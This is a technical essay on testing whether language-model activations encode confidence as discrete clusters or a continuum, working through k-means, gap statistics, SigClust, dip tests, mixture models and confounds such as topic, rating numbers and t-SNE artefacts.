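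No one appears to have published the distributions of activations inside confidence bins. The closest study grouped them by correctness instead. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models questions with correct and incorrect answers and computed one centroid for each kind of answer. Scoring new answers by their distance to the two centroids did about as well as a linear probe (within 0.02 AUC). Using k-means to split each kind into two or three groups, and scoring by those instead, lowered performance by 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points. The researchers conclude that each kind forms a single cluster.

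A fall in performance doesn't establish that, as the two-state example shows. Suppose 80% of correct answers are in the upper state and 80% of incorrect answers are in the lower one. A single centroid for each kind of answer, at +0.6 and −0.6, gives an AUC of about 0.8. Splitting each kind into two groups puts centroids near −1 and +1 for both, so they no longer distinguish correct from incorrect answers and the AUC drops to about 0.5. The extra groups lower the AUC here because the activations really do form two states. This drop is far larger than the one Cho and colleagues measured, so their models are probably not this simple, but a histogram of the activations for each kind of answer would have been a more direct test.

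## K-means and the tests for real clusters

With quantile bins, a researcher chooses the groups before looking at the activations. K-means instead groups the activations by position alone, and the researcher then checks whether the groups differ in confidence. Because k-means returns as many groups as the researcher asks for, even if the data have no clusters, the evidence for discrete confidence states has to come from a separate test that compares the activations with unclustered data. Most of these tests define "unclustered" narrowly, and the definition often excludes activations that encode confidence smoothly.

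### How the algorithm works

Given activations h_i and a number k, k-means looks for k centroids, and a group z(i) for each activation, that minimise

Σ ‖h_i − μ_z(i)‖²

The usual procedure, Lloyd's algorithm, starts with k guesses for the centroids and alternates two steps:

1. Assign each activation to the nearest centroid.
2. Move each centroid to the mean of its activations.

Neither step can increase the sum, so the algorithm eventually stops changing the clusters. The solution it reaches may not be the best one, so researchers run it from several starting points and keep the solution with the lowest sum.

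K-means can split data into groups even when no gap separates them. In a simple example, seven evenly spaced points lie at positions 1 to 7 on a line, and the centroids start at 1 and 2. At first only the point at 1 belongs to the lower group, so the centroids move to 1 and 4.5. The point at 2 is now closer to the lower centroid, so it changes groups and the centroids move to 1.5 and 5. The point at 3 then changes groups too, the centroids move to 2 and 5.5, and the groups stop changing. K-means has separated {1, 2, 3} from {4, 5, 6, 7}, although 3 and 4 are no farther apart than any other neighboring points. The squared distances to the nearest centroid add up to 7, compared with 28 for distances to the overall mean, so the two groups explain 75% of the variance.

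### High scores without any clusters

Explained variance is therefore a poor sign of real groups. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best split into two is at the mean. The mean of each half is then σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ, from the overall mean, so the split explains 2/π of the variance, about 64%. For values spread evenly over an interval, k-means cuts the interval into k equal pieces. Each piece is 1/k as wide, so it has 1/k² of the variance, and k groups explain 1 − 1/k². That is 75% for two groups, 89% for three and 94% for four.

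Real states do not necessarily score higher. The table gives the share of variance that k-means with k = 2 explains in one dimension. The states are equally common and normally distributed, and the distance between their means is measured in standard deviations of a single state.

| Distribution | Variance explained by two groups |
|---|---|
| One normal distribution | 64% |
| Two states, 2 standard deviations apart | 68% |
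| Two states, 3 standard deviations apart | 75% |
| Evenly spread, no states | 75% |
| Two states, 4 standard deviations apart | 81% |
| Two states, 10 standard deviations apart | 96% |

Researchers sometimes plot explained variance against k and look for an "elbow", the point after which extra groups add little. Evenly spread values also produce an elbow. The second group adds 75 percentage points, the third 14 and the fourth 5, so the plot bends sharply at k = 2 even though the values don't form separate groups.

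In many dimensions the numbers are much smaller. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, prove that the best split of a multivariate normal distribution explains

(2/π) · λ₁ / Σλ_j

of the variance, where the λ_j are the variances along the principal components and λ₁ is the largest. If the leading component has 10% of the variance, two groups explain only 6.4%. The formula also shows where k-means cuts, which is across the direction in which the activations vary most. Nothing guarantees that this direction has anything to do with confidence.

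### A threshold that looks like two states

*Semantic Entropy Probes* contains a small k-means calculation that a reader could mistake for evidence of two states. To train a classifier, the researchers had to label each semantic entropy score H_i as high or low. They chose the threshold that minimises

Σ_low (H_i − mean_low)² + Σ_high (H_i − mean_high)²

This is the k-means objective with k = 2, applied to the scores rather than the activations. *SEReDeEP* (2025), a hallucination detector that uses the same kind of probe, describes the threshold as similar to one-dimensional k-means.

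The researchers made the split for practical reasons. They wanted to predict whether answers were right or wrong, which is itself a binary question, and to compare their probes with ones trained on correctness. They also note that the classifier outputs a probability, so it can still give a graded score.

The threshold also depends on the choice of questions, so it does not mark a boundary inside the model. If the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2.30 (the maximum for ten samples), the best threshold is 1.15. Adding an equal number of easy questions, on which all ten samples agree and the score is 0, lowers the threshold to about 0.84 without any change to the model.

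### Comparing the data with a reference

The gap statistic asks whether k-means does better on the real data than on data with no groups. Let W_k be the sum of squared distances to the nearest centroid. The researcher generates reference datasets by scattering points evenly over a box that encloses the real data, and computes

Gap(k) = (average of log W_k over the reference datasets) − log W_k

The usual rule picks the smallest k whose gap is at least as large as the gap for k + 1, allowing for sampling error. In one dimension, this rule gives sensible results for a linear code. If confidence is evenly spread, the data resemble the reference and the rule picks one group. It also picks one group for a single normal distribution, because adding a second centroid reduces the total squared distance to 36% of its original value, compared with 25% for the reference.

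The drawback of the gap statistic is its low sensitivity. When two equal states are two standard deviations apart, a second centroid still leaves 32% of the variance within clusters, so the gap statistic indicates one group. The states must be slightly more than three standard deviations apart before a second centroid reduces this variance by a larger fraction than it does in the reference data.

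A curved code can cause the opposite error, where the test finds clusters that don't exist. Points spread evenly along a semicircle occupy little of the box around them. Adding a second centroid reduces their total squared distance to the nearest centroid to 32% of its original value, compared with 40% for points that fill the box, so the gap rises and the test reports at least two groups. The gap is even larger at k = 3, so a researcher could mistake a smooth arc for several discrete states.

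SigClust uses a different reference, a single normal distribution. Huang and colleagues describe the steps, which are roughly as follows:

1. Run k-means with k = 2 and compute the cluster index, the squared distance within the groups divided by the total.
2. Estimate the variance of the data along each principal component.
3. Simulate many datasets from one normal distribution with those variances, and compute the cluster index of each.
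4. Take as the p-value the share of simulated datasets with an index at least as low as the real one.

SigClust defines a cluster as a set of points from one normal distribution. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) notes that this distribution can be stretched rather than round. A significant result therefore means that the data do not follow a single normal distribution, which is much weaker than showing that they form groups. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that evenly spread data may not count as one cluster.

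This is a serious problem when testing confidence for clusters, because evenly spread values in one dimension have a cluster index of 0.25, compared with 0.36 for a normal distribution. With enough questions, SigClust would find "clusters" in a perfectly linear code because the researcher had chosen questions that cover the range of confidence evenly. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) describes SigClust as unsuited to data that are not normal, and proposes a reference distribution that needs only a single peak.

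The second step is also difficult with thousands of dimensions. The original version of SigClust estimated a background noise level and raised every smaller variance to that level. Huang and colleagues show that if one direction dominates, raising the smaller variances makes that direction's share of the total variance too small. The simulated datasets then have cluster indexes that are too high, and the real data look clustered by comparison. Their correction subtracts a constant from the largest estimated variances. It can also produce false positives when those variances are not very large, so they recommend combining the two methods. *Consistency of Lloyd's Algorithm Under Perturbations* (2023) describes another option, reducing the data to a few dimensions before running the test.

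Because both tests rely on k-means, they can also miss a rare state. Suppose 2% of questions put a model in a "don't know" state, four standard deviations from the rest. Giving this state its own centroid reduces the average squared distance by 0.02 × 0.98 × 4², or 0.31. Splitting the questions into two equal groups along an unrelated direction, with a standard deviation of 1, reduces it by 0.64, so with k = 2, k-means will leave the rare state inside a larger group.

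### Looking for two peaks

Hartigan's dip test checks whether data have more than one peak, without using k-means. The dip is the largest vertical distance between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the closest single-peaked distribution. To get a p-value, the researcher compares this dip with dips from random samples from a uniform distribution, the standard single-peaked reference.

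The test does not assume normality, so it does not mistake a skewed or evenly spread distribution for two groups. It needs a single number per question, so someone first has to choose a direction to project the activations onto. Choosing that direction from the same activations can produce two peaks even when the data has no separate groups.

To see how, suppose we randomly label n activations of pure noise, half "confident" and half "unsure", and use the difference between the two groups' means as the direction. Each activation contributed to its own group's mean, so it is shifted slightly towards that group's side. In d dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, the groups are centred at about ±√(d/n) along this direction. With 4,000 dimensions and 1,000 questions, their centres are four standard deviations apart, so the histogram has two clear peaks even though the labels are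 random. The peaks disappear on new questions, so the direction must come from one set of questions and the histogram from another.

A curved code can also lead the dip test to indicate separate clusters where there are none. Suppose activations are spread evenly along a semicircle and a researcher projects them onto the line between its ends. Near the ends, the arc runs almost at right angles to that line, so many activations land close together. The histogram is lowest in the middle and rises steeply towards both sides, so the dip test would indicate more than one peak. However, a third of the activations lie in the central half of the line, whereas two well-separated states would leave very few there. Measuring position along the fitted curve instead of the straight line removes the false peaks.

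Two peaks can also appear when a dataset has few questions of medium difficulty. Running the dip test within a single confidence bin reduces this risk.

### States that are too close together to see

The dip test can miss real states because two equally common, normally distributed states with the same standard deviation σ produce two peaks only if their means are more than 2σ apart. If the means are at −m and +m along some direction, the second derivative of the combined density at the midpoint has the same sign as m² − σ². The midpoint is therefore a valley between two peaks if m is greater than σ, and the top of a single peak otherwise.

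This limit corresponds to a high AUC. The difference between random draws from the two states is normally distributed with mean 2m and standard deviation σ√2. The chance that it is positive, which is the AUC for telling the states apart, is

AUC = Φ(2m / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At the limit of 2σ this is Φ(√2), or about 0.92. If position along the direction separates the states with an AUC of 0.92 or less, there is only one peak to find, however many questions the researcher collects.

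The directions that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found for TriviaQA had AUCs of 0.73 to 0.83. If right and wrong answers were two equal, normally distributed states, they would be only 0.9 to 1.3 standard deviations apart, and a histogram would show a single peak. But an AUC for correctness can be low even when the states are far apart, as in the previous section's example of two clear states with an AUC of about 0.8. A modest AUC from a correctness probe therefore can't establish whether discrete states exist or, if they do, whether a histogram would show them.

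Just above the limit, the peaks are hard to detect. At 2.5 standard deviations apart, the density at the midpoint is only 13% below the peaks. In a sample of 300 questions, a strip half a standard deviation wide would contain about 27 questions at the midpoint and 31 at a peak. Each count would vary by about 5 by chance. At three standard deviations, where the AUC is 0.98, the dip is 36% and much easier to see.

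Below the limit, the only remaining evidence is the exact shape of the single peak, and a continuous code can produce nearly the same shape. Two states at the limit produce a peak flatter than a normal distribution. So does a linear code in which confidence is evenly spread and accounts for 65% of the variance along the direction, with normally distributed noise accounting for the rest. If the total variance is the same, the two distributions also have the same mean, skewness and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are). Distinguishing them would take a very large sample and a firm assumption that the noise is normal.

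### Mixtures against continuous models

Instead of looking for peaks, a researcher can fit a model of each hypothesis and see which one predicts new activations better. A mixture model represents a discrete code with K states:

p(h) = Σ π_k N(h; μ_k, Σ_k)

Here π_k is the share of questions in state k, and N is a normal density with mean μ_k and covariance Σ_k. For a continuous code, each question has a hidden position t, and

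h = g(t) + noise

where g is a straight line or a smooth curve. The researcher fits both models to some of the questions and compares the average log-likelihood of the rest. Using held-out questions matters because a mixture with more states always fits its own training data at least as well.

A fair comparison requires a suitable continuous model. The simplest one, factor analysis, uses a straight line and assumes that t is normally distributed. If confidence is skewed or evenly spread, a mixture model can fit better even when there are no discrete states, because it can combine several normal distributions to approximate a single non-normal one.

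Psychologists have met the same problem with models that sort people into groups by how they change over time. In *Distributional Assumptions of Growth Mixture Models*, Bauer and Curran (2003) showed that skewed data from a single population can make two groups appear to fit better than one.

Confidence is often very skewed, as it was for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the previous section. If that model's activations were linear in the probability of its answer, they would form a dense cluster with a long tail. A two-state mixture would fit a narrow normal distribution to the cluster and a broad one to the tail, and a researcher might label them "certain" and "uncertain". The continuous model should therefore allow any distribution of t and allow g to bend.

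Repeating the comparison with more questions also helps. If a model has three states and the mixture describes each one correctly, the best number of components should settle at three. A smooth path has no correct number of components, so the best number tends to keep rising as more data support finer approximations. Finding three components with 1,000 questions and seven with 50,000 would suggest that the mixture is dividing up a continuum.

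### Why stable groups can still be artificial

Another common check is to repeat the clustering on different samples and measure how often the results agree, since only real groups should reappear. This works for a round cloud of points, because the direction of the cut is arbitrary and changes from sample to sample.

With a long, thin cloud, however, k-means cuts across the middle every time because that cut reduces the squared distances most. For a single normal distribution in one dimension, the cut found from n points varies with a standard deviation of about 1.66σ/√n. Cuts found from two independent samples of 1,000 points would group about 98% of points the same way. An evenly spread linear code or a smooth arc would also give stable groups. Stability therefore shows only that k-means has found a consistent place to cut, though instability is still a good reason to reject a set of clusters.

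### One peak for right answers and one for wrong

No one appears to have run this set of tests on graded confidence. Cho and colleagues come closest, concluding that right and wrong answers each form a single cluster. But they use "confidence" to mean a model's internal representation of correctness, and their evidence for single clusters is weak.

Most of the signal comes from a small subspace of the activations. The researchers used partial least squares, which finds the directions that covary most with the labels, and then trained linear probes on different numbers of these directions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the probes did best with 2 to 8 directions in all 11 models. For example, GPT-2's AUC rose from 0.718 with one direction to 0.758 with three, then fell to 0.621 with 32.

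A linear probe combines all its inputs into a single score, so the result is still one direction, and these figures don't mean that correctness follows a path through 2 to 8 dimensions. The extra dimensions help the probe find that direction more accurately, but with too many, it starts to fit noise.

In nine of the models, Cho and colleagues compared linear probes with other classifiers in an 8-dimensional subspace. Their figures support their finding that non-linear classifiers add little, since nearest-neighbour and kernel methods never beat the linear probe's AUC by more than 0.002. However, a method based on the outer boundary of each class scored between 0.022 and 0.051 lower than the linear probe in every model, although they report that all the methods were within 0.02 of it. The results are evidence against a strongly non-linear boundary, at least within the subspace. But the researchers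 selected that subspace for its linear relation to the labels, so it may have excluded other structure.

The claim about single peaks relies mainly on a test that gives each class extra k-means centroids. The published test covers only one model, Qwen2-7B, and its figures are means over five splits of the questions, with standard deviations.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.910 ± 0.039 |
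| One centroid per class | 0.913 ± 0.043 |
| Two centroids per class | 0.886 ± 0.044 |
| Three centroids per class | 0.897 ± 0.045 |

The losses from extra centroids are smaller than the variation between divisions. The methods shared the same divisions, so their differences may be more consistent than the standard deviations imply, but Cho and colleagues don't report the differences within each division. The explanation that each class has one peak also doesn't easily explain why three centroids did better than two.

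Even a reliable loss would be ambiguous. Two real states can cause a loss, as the previous section showed, but k-means could also cause one by cutting each class across its largest remaining variation, which might be the style or topic of the answer.

Cho and colleagues also tried to predict correctness from features that need no labels, and reached AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.62. One of these features was the distance from an activation to the nearest k-means centroid, which scored 0.52 to 0.56 in the three models tested. This distance leaves out the most relevant information, which cluster the activation belongs to, so its low AUC doesn't show that clusters are unrelated to correctness. If right and wrong answers formed two perfect clusters of the same shape, activations in both would be equally far from their nearest centroid on average. The distance would then have an AUC of 0.5, even though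 cluster membership would identify every right answer.

Another limitation is that the models were reading answers supplied by the researchers. When Qwen2-7B chose its own answers to multiple-choice questions, the AUC of the centroid method fell from 0.957 to 0.688. The shape of the activations may also change when a model answers for itself. Even if the activations for right answers have a single peak, those answers could include both confident answers and lucky guesses. A single peak would count against widely separated confidence states only if the answers covered a broad range of confidence, and the study did not measure that range.

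### Clusters of sentences and words

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* relates k-means groups to a measure closer to graded confidence. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to reach a goal. At many points in its reasoning, they made it choose a move immediately and recorded the probability of each option. Separately, they reduced a sample of 25,000 sentence activations to 100 principal components and ran k-means with k = 12.

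Some groups correspond to different stages of a decision. In one group, the model already gave an average probability of 0.933 to the move it would eventually make. Another group contained 14.0% of the sentences at which the preferred move became final, but only 5.9% of comparison sentences from similar positions in the same decisions.

The groups differ in average confidence, but so would slices of a continuum, so this difference alone doesn't establish separate "decided" and "deciding" states. The groups only weakly matched independent labels for each sentence's function, such as reading the grid or working out a move. The normalised mutual information between the groups and the labels was 0.131, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

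The researchers chose k-means partly because it assigns every sentence to a group, whereas HDBSCAN left 77.1% of them unassigned. One would expect this if the data formed a broad cloud with a few dense regions, and it makes 12 compact states unlikely. It doesn't show that the cloud encodes confidence smoothly, because a density-based method can also miss real groups that are too diffuse to detect in 100 dimensions.

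The behavioural results suggest gradual change. The chance that the preferred move changed between consecutive measurements fell from 13.3% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9% in the last tenth. These figures are averages over many decisions, so an individual decision could still settle abruptly.

K-means can also produce meaningful groups even when there are no gaps between them. At layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, K-means sorts individual tokens into 64 groups that mostly correspond to types of word or subject matter, such as verbs, adjectives, place names and biomedical terms. Repeatedly splitting each group in two gives 2,048 smaller ones. Some are quite specific. For example, the word "in" has separate groups for its use after a verb, at the start of a sentence and in medical text. Other splits seem arbitrary, with "is" and "was" appearing on both sides.

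The examples nearest to a centroid usually have something obvious in common, but this is weak evidence that the group is real, because they would also have similar confidence if k-means had divided a smooth range of confidence into ten pieces. The examples near the boundaries are a better test, since real groups should have few examples there. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) extends SigClust to trees of clusters, so a researcher could test each split instead of splitting until there is a preset number of clusters, though the test would still assume normality.

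None of the groups described for Qwen is a level of confidence. K-means groups tokens mainly by whatever varies most between them, which here seems to be the word and its subject. To look for confidence states, a researcher would have to remove that variation or run the tests along a direction already known to track confidence.

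## Other causes of clusters in activations

A cluster with a real gap around it can still be unrelated to confidence. Activations also separate by the number a model is about to write, the subject of the question, the wording of the prompt, and how researchers choose and process their examples. If any of these correlates with confidence, the groups will differ in average confidence and look like confidence states. Each cause leaves a sign that researchers can check for. Most of the evidence comes from work on truth or correctness, so estimates of how strongly these causes affect confidence rest partly on inference.

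### The number a model is about to write

Models use very little of a numerical confidence scale. When Dai and Wang asked six models for ratings from 0 to 100, each model's three most common ratings made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its answers, and each used only 15 to 28 different integers. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 more often than any other number, and LLaMA-4-Maverick wrote 90.

A researcher who records activations just before the rating could therefore find a few tight groups, one for each popular number. If h is the final activation after normalisation, and u₉₀ and u₉₅ are the unembedding vectors for two numbers that each have a single token, then

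log [p(95)/p(90)] = h·(u₉₅ − u₉₀)

Suppose the model makes 95 nine times as likely as 90 on some questions, and the reverse on others. The dot product is then ln 9 for the first set and −ln 9 for the second, a gap of about 4.4. Questions on which the two numbers are almost equally likely would fall in the gap, so the groups would be distinct only if such questions were rare.

Dai and Wang studied ratings and token probabilities, not activations, so these groups are only a prediction. But their experiments with unusual scales suggest that ratings cluster at round numbers rather than at particular levels of confidence. On a scale from 0 to 73, 71% to 83% of each model's ratings were still multiples of 5. On a scale from 3 to 38, where multiples of 5 make up 19% of the integers, 58% to 68% of ratings were multiples of 5. Up to 21% of a model's ratings fell clearly outside that scale. On a scale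 from 60 to 100, the middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's ratings covered little more than one point, or 3.1% of the range.

If the clusters come from the number the model writes as its rating, they should match the ratings and appear mainly in late layers, close to the output. The simplest control is to record activations before the prompt asks for a rating. Kumaran and colleagues could steer Gemma's confidence at the line break after its answer, so activations at that point already contain information related to confidence.

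Another control is to change the rating scale. Suppose the activations form three groups, one each for ratings of 90, 95 and 100. On a whole-number scale from 0 to 10, the questions rated 95 would have to share a rating with others. If the three groups then become two, they probably represented the numbers rather than levels of uncertainty. A stricter control would use letters and shuffle their meanings between prompts, so that "B" means near certainty in one prompt and no chance in the next.

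### Topic and task

K-means splits activations along the direction in which they vary most, which is often the difference between subjects. Suppose maths and trivia questions have centroids 6 units apart, while confidence varies along another direction with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. Separating the subjects reduces the average squared distance to the centroid by 3², or 9. The best split by confidence reduces it by only 2/π, or about 0.64, so k-means with k = 2 will group the activations by subject.

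These groups could still predict whether the model is right. If it answers 80% of the maths questions and 30% of the trivia questions correctly, and the two sets are the same size, group membership alone gives an AUC of 0.75 for correctness. A researcher might call the groups "confident" and "unsure", although membership doesn't help predict which maths questions the model will get right.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in real activations. They recorded activations from three models at the end of each answer to questions from seven datasets. In a two-dimensional plot for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, maths and biology questions formed separate groups, while three sets of general factual questions partly mixed. The difference between right and wrong answers was much less visible than the difference between tasks.

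The researchers also trained a linear probe for correctness on each dataset. Most probes did much worse on the other datasets, and most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The exceptions were the probes for TriviaQA and NQ, two sets of factual questions, which had a similarity above 0.7 and worked well on each other's questions. Neither a probe trained on six datasets nor the best weighted sum of those datasets' individual probes worked well on the seventh.

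"Orthogonal" is too strong for some of these results. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero. As with Cohen and colleagues' probes, low similarity doesn't rule out a shared component. Similarity between probes also explained only about 35% of the variation in how well they transferred. Even so, anyone running k-means on these pooled datasets should expect to find clusters that match the tasks before any related to correctness.

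Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, ran into this problem when they combined solutions to school maths problems with political opinions. They wanted methods to score correct solutions high, incorrect solutions low and opinions in the middle, but some methods separated the examples by dataset instead.

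To test whether clusters reflect more than topic, a researcher could find them in one task and apply them to another. After subtracting each task's mean activation, the researcher would assign the new task's questions to the nearest of the original centroids and check whether the groups still differ in confidence. A difference would be strong evidence that the groups are not just topics. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret because a real state might lie in a different direction in each task. One task can also cover many subjects, so it helps to check whether the groups differ in confidence among questions on the same subject.

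### A more prominent feature

Even within one task, an irrelevant property can dominate the activations. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues showed this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), using film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it each review twice, once with a statement that the review was positive and once with a statement that it was negative. PCA and k-means with two groups both recovered the review's sentiment well from these pairs of activations, without labels.

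The researchers then added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Both methods now separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts, and their accuracy on sentiment fell to chance, 50%. The activations still contained the sentiment, since a PCA plot showed it as a weaker division within the two main groups.

An opinion in the prompt had a similar effect. When the prompt stated whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive, the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the groups may only reflect whether the word attributed to Alice matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than Alice's opinion. The same doubt applies to any cluster that a researcher names after looking at its members.

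*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) suggests why "Banana" matters even though it appears in both versions of a prompt and should cancel when one activation is subtracted from the other. Models may also represent combinations of features, such as whether exactly one of "positive" and "Banana" is present. Such a combination differs between the two versions, so subtraction doesn't remove it.

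One might hope to exclude irrelevant features by demanding logical consistency. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe p on pairs of contradictory statements, x⁺ and x⁻, to minimise

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

But a probe can make both terms of the CCS loss zero by giving x⁺ a value of 1 and x⁻ a value of 0 for every Banana prompt, and the reverse for every Shed prompt. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a probe can do this with any two-valued property of the questions. A probe that always gives 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, so CCS pushes the probe's outputs towards 0 and 1. Finding two values in those outputs is therefore no evidence that the model has two states.

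Later work has reduced the problem without solving it. Laurito and colleagues average the two activations in each pair, cluster the averages with HDBSCAN, and then normalise the activations separately within each cluster, which removes much of the difference between Banana and Shed. In Mistral-7B, this raised accuracy on sentiment from 0.51 to 0.81 for a PCA-based method and from 0.53 to about 0.77 for CCS, compared with 0.94 for a probe trained with labels. They also failed to reproduce another of Farquhar and colleagues' results, in which Alice always misclassified texts about companies, so not every distraction has a reliable effect.

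Canavan and colleagues tested more realistic distractions on Llama 3.1 8B. Stating that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On political statements, nearly all the methods tracked the speaker's political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even when the question in the prompt was about accuracy. They also tried Laurito and colleagues' normalisation on some of their data and did not think it changed their conclusions.

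A property may also be too weak for an unsupervised method to find. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a method that searches for labels a model can predict from one another. The method did no better than chance when the intended label was whether a poem mentioned the sun but the task description asked only which poem was better. Similarly, activations could encode confidence even if the clusters reflect some other property. A cluster could also represent one kind of doubt rather than one level of it.

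A researcher can test whether a clustering method picks out the most prominent feature by inserting an irrelevant word into the text. If the activations then cluster by that word, the original clusters may have reflected some other incidental property.

### Labels and the choice of examples

Leaving out the middle of the confidence range, as Ji and colleagues did in their plot, creates two groups even when the code is perfectly linear. Suppose 11 questions have confidence values of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and each activation lies at the same value along one direction. The best split into two groups explains 75% of the variance, as it does for any evenly spread values. Now keep only the three lowest and the three highest:

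0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, 0.9, 1

The same procedure explains 96% of the variance, about as much as for two real states ten standard deviations apart.

Ordinary variation between questions doesn't necessarily hide the gap left by omitting those with middling confidence. If confidence is evenly spread from 0 to 1 and noise along the direction has a standard deviation of 0.3, a histogram of all the questions has one broad peak. A histogram of only the top and bottom tenths by confidence has two peaks with a clear dip between them, because their average positions, 0.95 and 0.05, are three standard deviations apart.

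Combining an easy dataset with a hard one can also produce clusters. If this is the cause, the clusters merge when the researcher adds questions of middling confidence, so adding them both identifies the problem and fixes it. Drawing an equal number of questions from each tenth of the confidence scale also helps, provided that every tenth contains enough questions.

Difficulty labels are a poor basis for this sampling. Shi and colleagues asked a small Qwen model HotpotQA questions labeled easy, medium or hard, and sampled several answers to each. The number of different meanings among a question's answers overlapped heavily across the three levels. A gap between "easy" and "hard" questions might therefore reflect their style or subject more than the model's confidence.

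Binary training labels can also produce a false gap in a probe's output. A logistic probe converts its linear score z to a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If z is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 4, 58% of the probabilities are below 0.1 or above 0.9, and only 8% are between 0.4 and 0.6. A histogram of the probabilities then has a peak at each end even though z has only one peak, so researchers looking for discrete states should plot z instead.

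### Wording and length

Small changes to a prompt can make clusters appear. Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla questions about common misconceptions with three versions of the instructions. With the plain version, true and false answers were not visibly separated. Telling the model to take each question literally, with or without a story about a careful professor, made the groups somewhat clearer and k-means more accurate. The effect was less consistent in other models. If activations form groups under one prompt template, a researcher should check that the same questions stay together under several others. Mixing templates in one dataset would be worse, because the activations could then group by template, as they did with "Banana" and "Shed".

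Refusals are likely to form tight clusters because they reuse the same phrases. Two answers that both end with an apology and an offer to help have nearly the same text just before the last token, so their activations at that token may be close together even if the model refused for different reasons. Length can also matter if unsure answers are longer, because the last token then comes at a later position and follows different kinds of words.

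Length has another effect when activations are averaged over a whole sentence or answer. If the noise at each token were independent, the average over 45 tokens would vary a third as much as the average over 5. Long passages would gather near the centre with short ones spread out around them, and a density-based method might report the long ones as a cluster.

Researchers can detect each case by checking whether members of a group share phrases or have similar lengths. They can remove both influences by reading the activation at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. For activations after the answer, they can compare answers of equal length and have the model write them in a fixed format.

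### Scaling and plotting

In some transformers, a few activation dimensions have values far larger than the rest. If one dimension has a standard deviation of 100 and 3,999 others have a standard deviation of 1, the large one accounts for 71% of the total variance, so k-means will mostly group activations by that dimension. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation prevents this, but it also gives pure-noise dimensions as much weight as any other. Groups that vanish when a researcher removes two or three dimensions need an explanation other than discrete states of uncertainty.

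Scaling every activation to the same length can create clusters from points spread evenly along a straight line. Suppose that, after a reduction to two dimensions, activations are evenly spread from (−5, 1) to (5, 1). Dividing each by its length moves them onto an arc. About 59% then have a first coordinate below −0.9 or above 0.9, and only 12% have one between −0.5 and 0.5. The effect is stronger when the line passes closer to the origin, so subtracting the mean before scaling can make it worse. If the clusters appear only after scaling, the scaling probably produced them.

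PCA can turn noise into a smooth arch when neighbouring centroids share questions, although it can't bend a straight line, because it only rotates and projects the data. Suppose a researcher averages activations over a sliding window that always contains half of the questions, moving from the least confident half to the most confident. Even if confidence has no effect on the activations, neighbouring centroids have similar errors because their windows overlap. In many dimensions, the first component then explains about 61% of the variance between centroids and changes steadily along the sequence. The second explains about 15% and falls and rises again, so the plot shows an arch with crowded ends. An arch that still appears after the researcher shuffles the confidence values is an artefact of this kind. The researcher can prevent it by using bins that don't overlap and by using different questions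 for choosing the components and for plotting.

Plots made with t-SNE need even more caution. The method arranges points on a page so that close neighbours in the original data stay close. For points i and j at distance d_ij, it begins by computing

p(j | i) = exp(−d_ij²/2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik²/2σ_i²)

where σ_i sets the size of the neighbourhood around point i. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the plot does not change. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this fact to prove that a perfectly clustered plot can come from data with almost no difference between distances within groups and distances between them.

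Noise in many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance between activations. Suppose points in the same group are 10 units apart and points in different groups are 20 apart. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,000 dimensions adds about 8,000 to each squared distance, so the distances become about 90 and 92. t-SNE could still draw much the same picture as it would without the noise. The groups in this example are real, but the plot doesn't show how small the gap between them is compared with everything else that varies.

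t-SNE can also produce patterns from almost nothing. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points that were all equally far apart, then changed the squared distances by no more than 1%. Different changes of this size, which they chose deliberately, gave strikingly different plots. They also cite work by Chari and Pachter on single-cell data, which found heavy distortion in both t-SNE and a similar method called UMAP.

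Azizian and colleagues plotted the seven tasks with t-SNE, so the width of the gaps means little. Their probes transferred poorly between tasks, which is separate evidence that the tasks differ. To check a gap in such a plot, a researcher can measure distances in the original activations, or make the same plot from simulated data with a linear code and a similar amount of noise.

### Signs, controls and what the controls can erase

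| Cause | Sign | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Number about to be written | Groups match the ratings and appear late | Record activations before the request for a rating; change the scale |
| Topic, dataset or task | Groups match the source of the questions | Cluster within one task and test on another |
| More prominent feature | Groups switch when an irrelevant word is added | Remove known distractions; cluster along directions that track confidence |
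| Missing middle | Groups merge when middling questions are added | Sample evenly across the confidence range |
| Binary training labels | Two peaks in the probabilities, one in the raw scores | Plot the raw scores |
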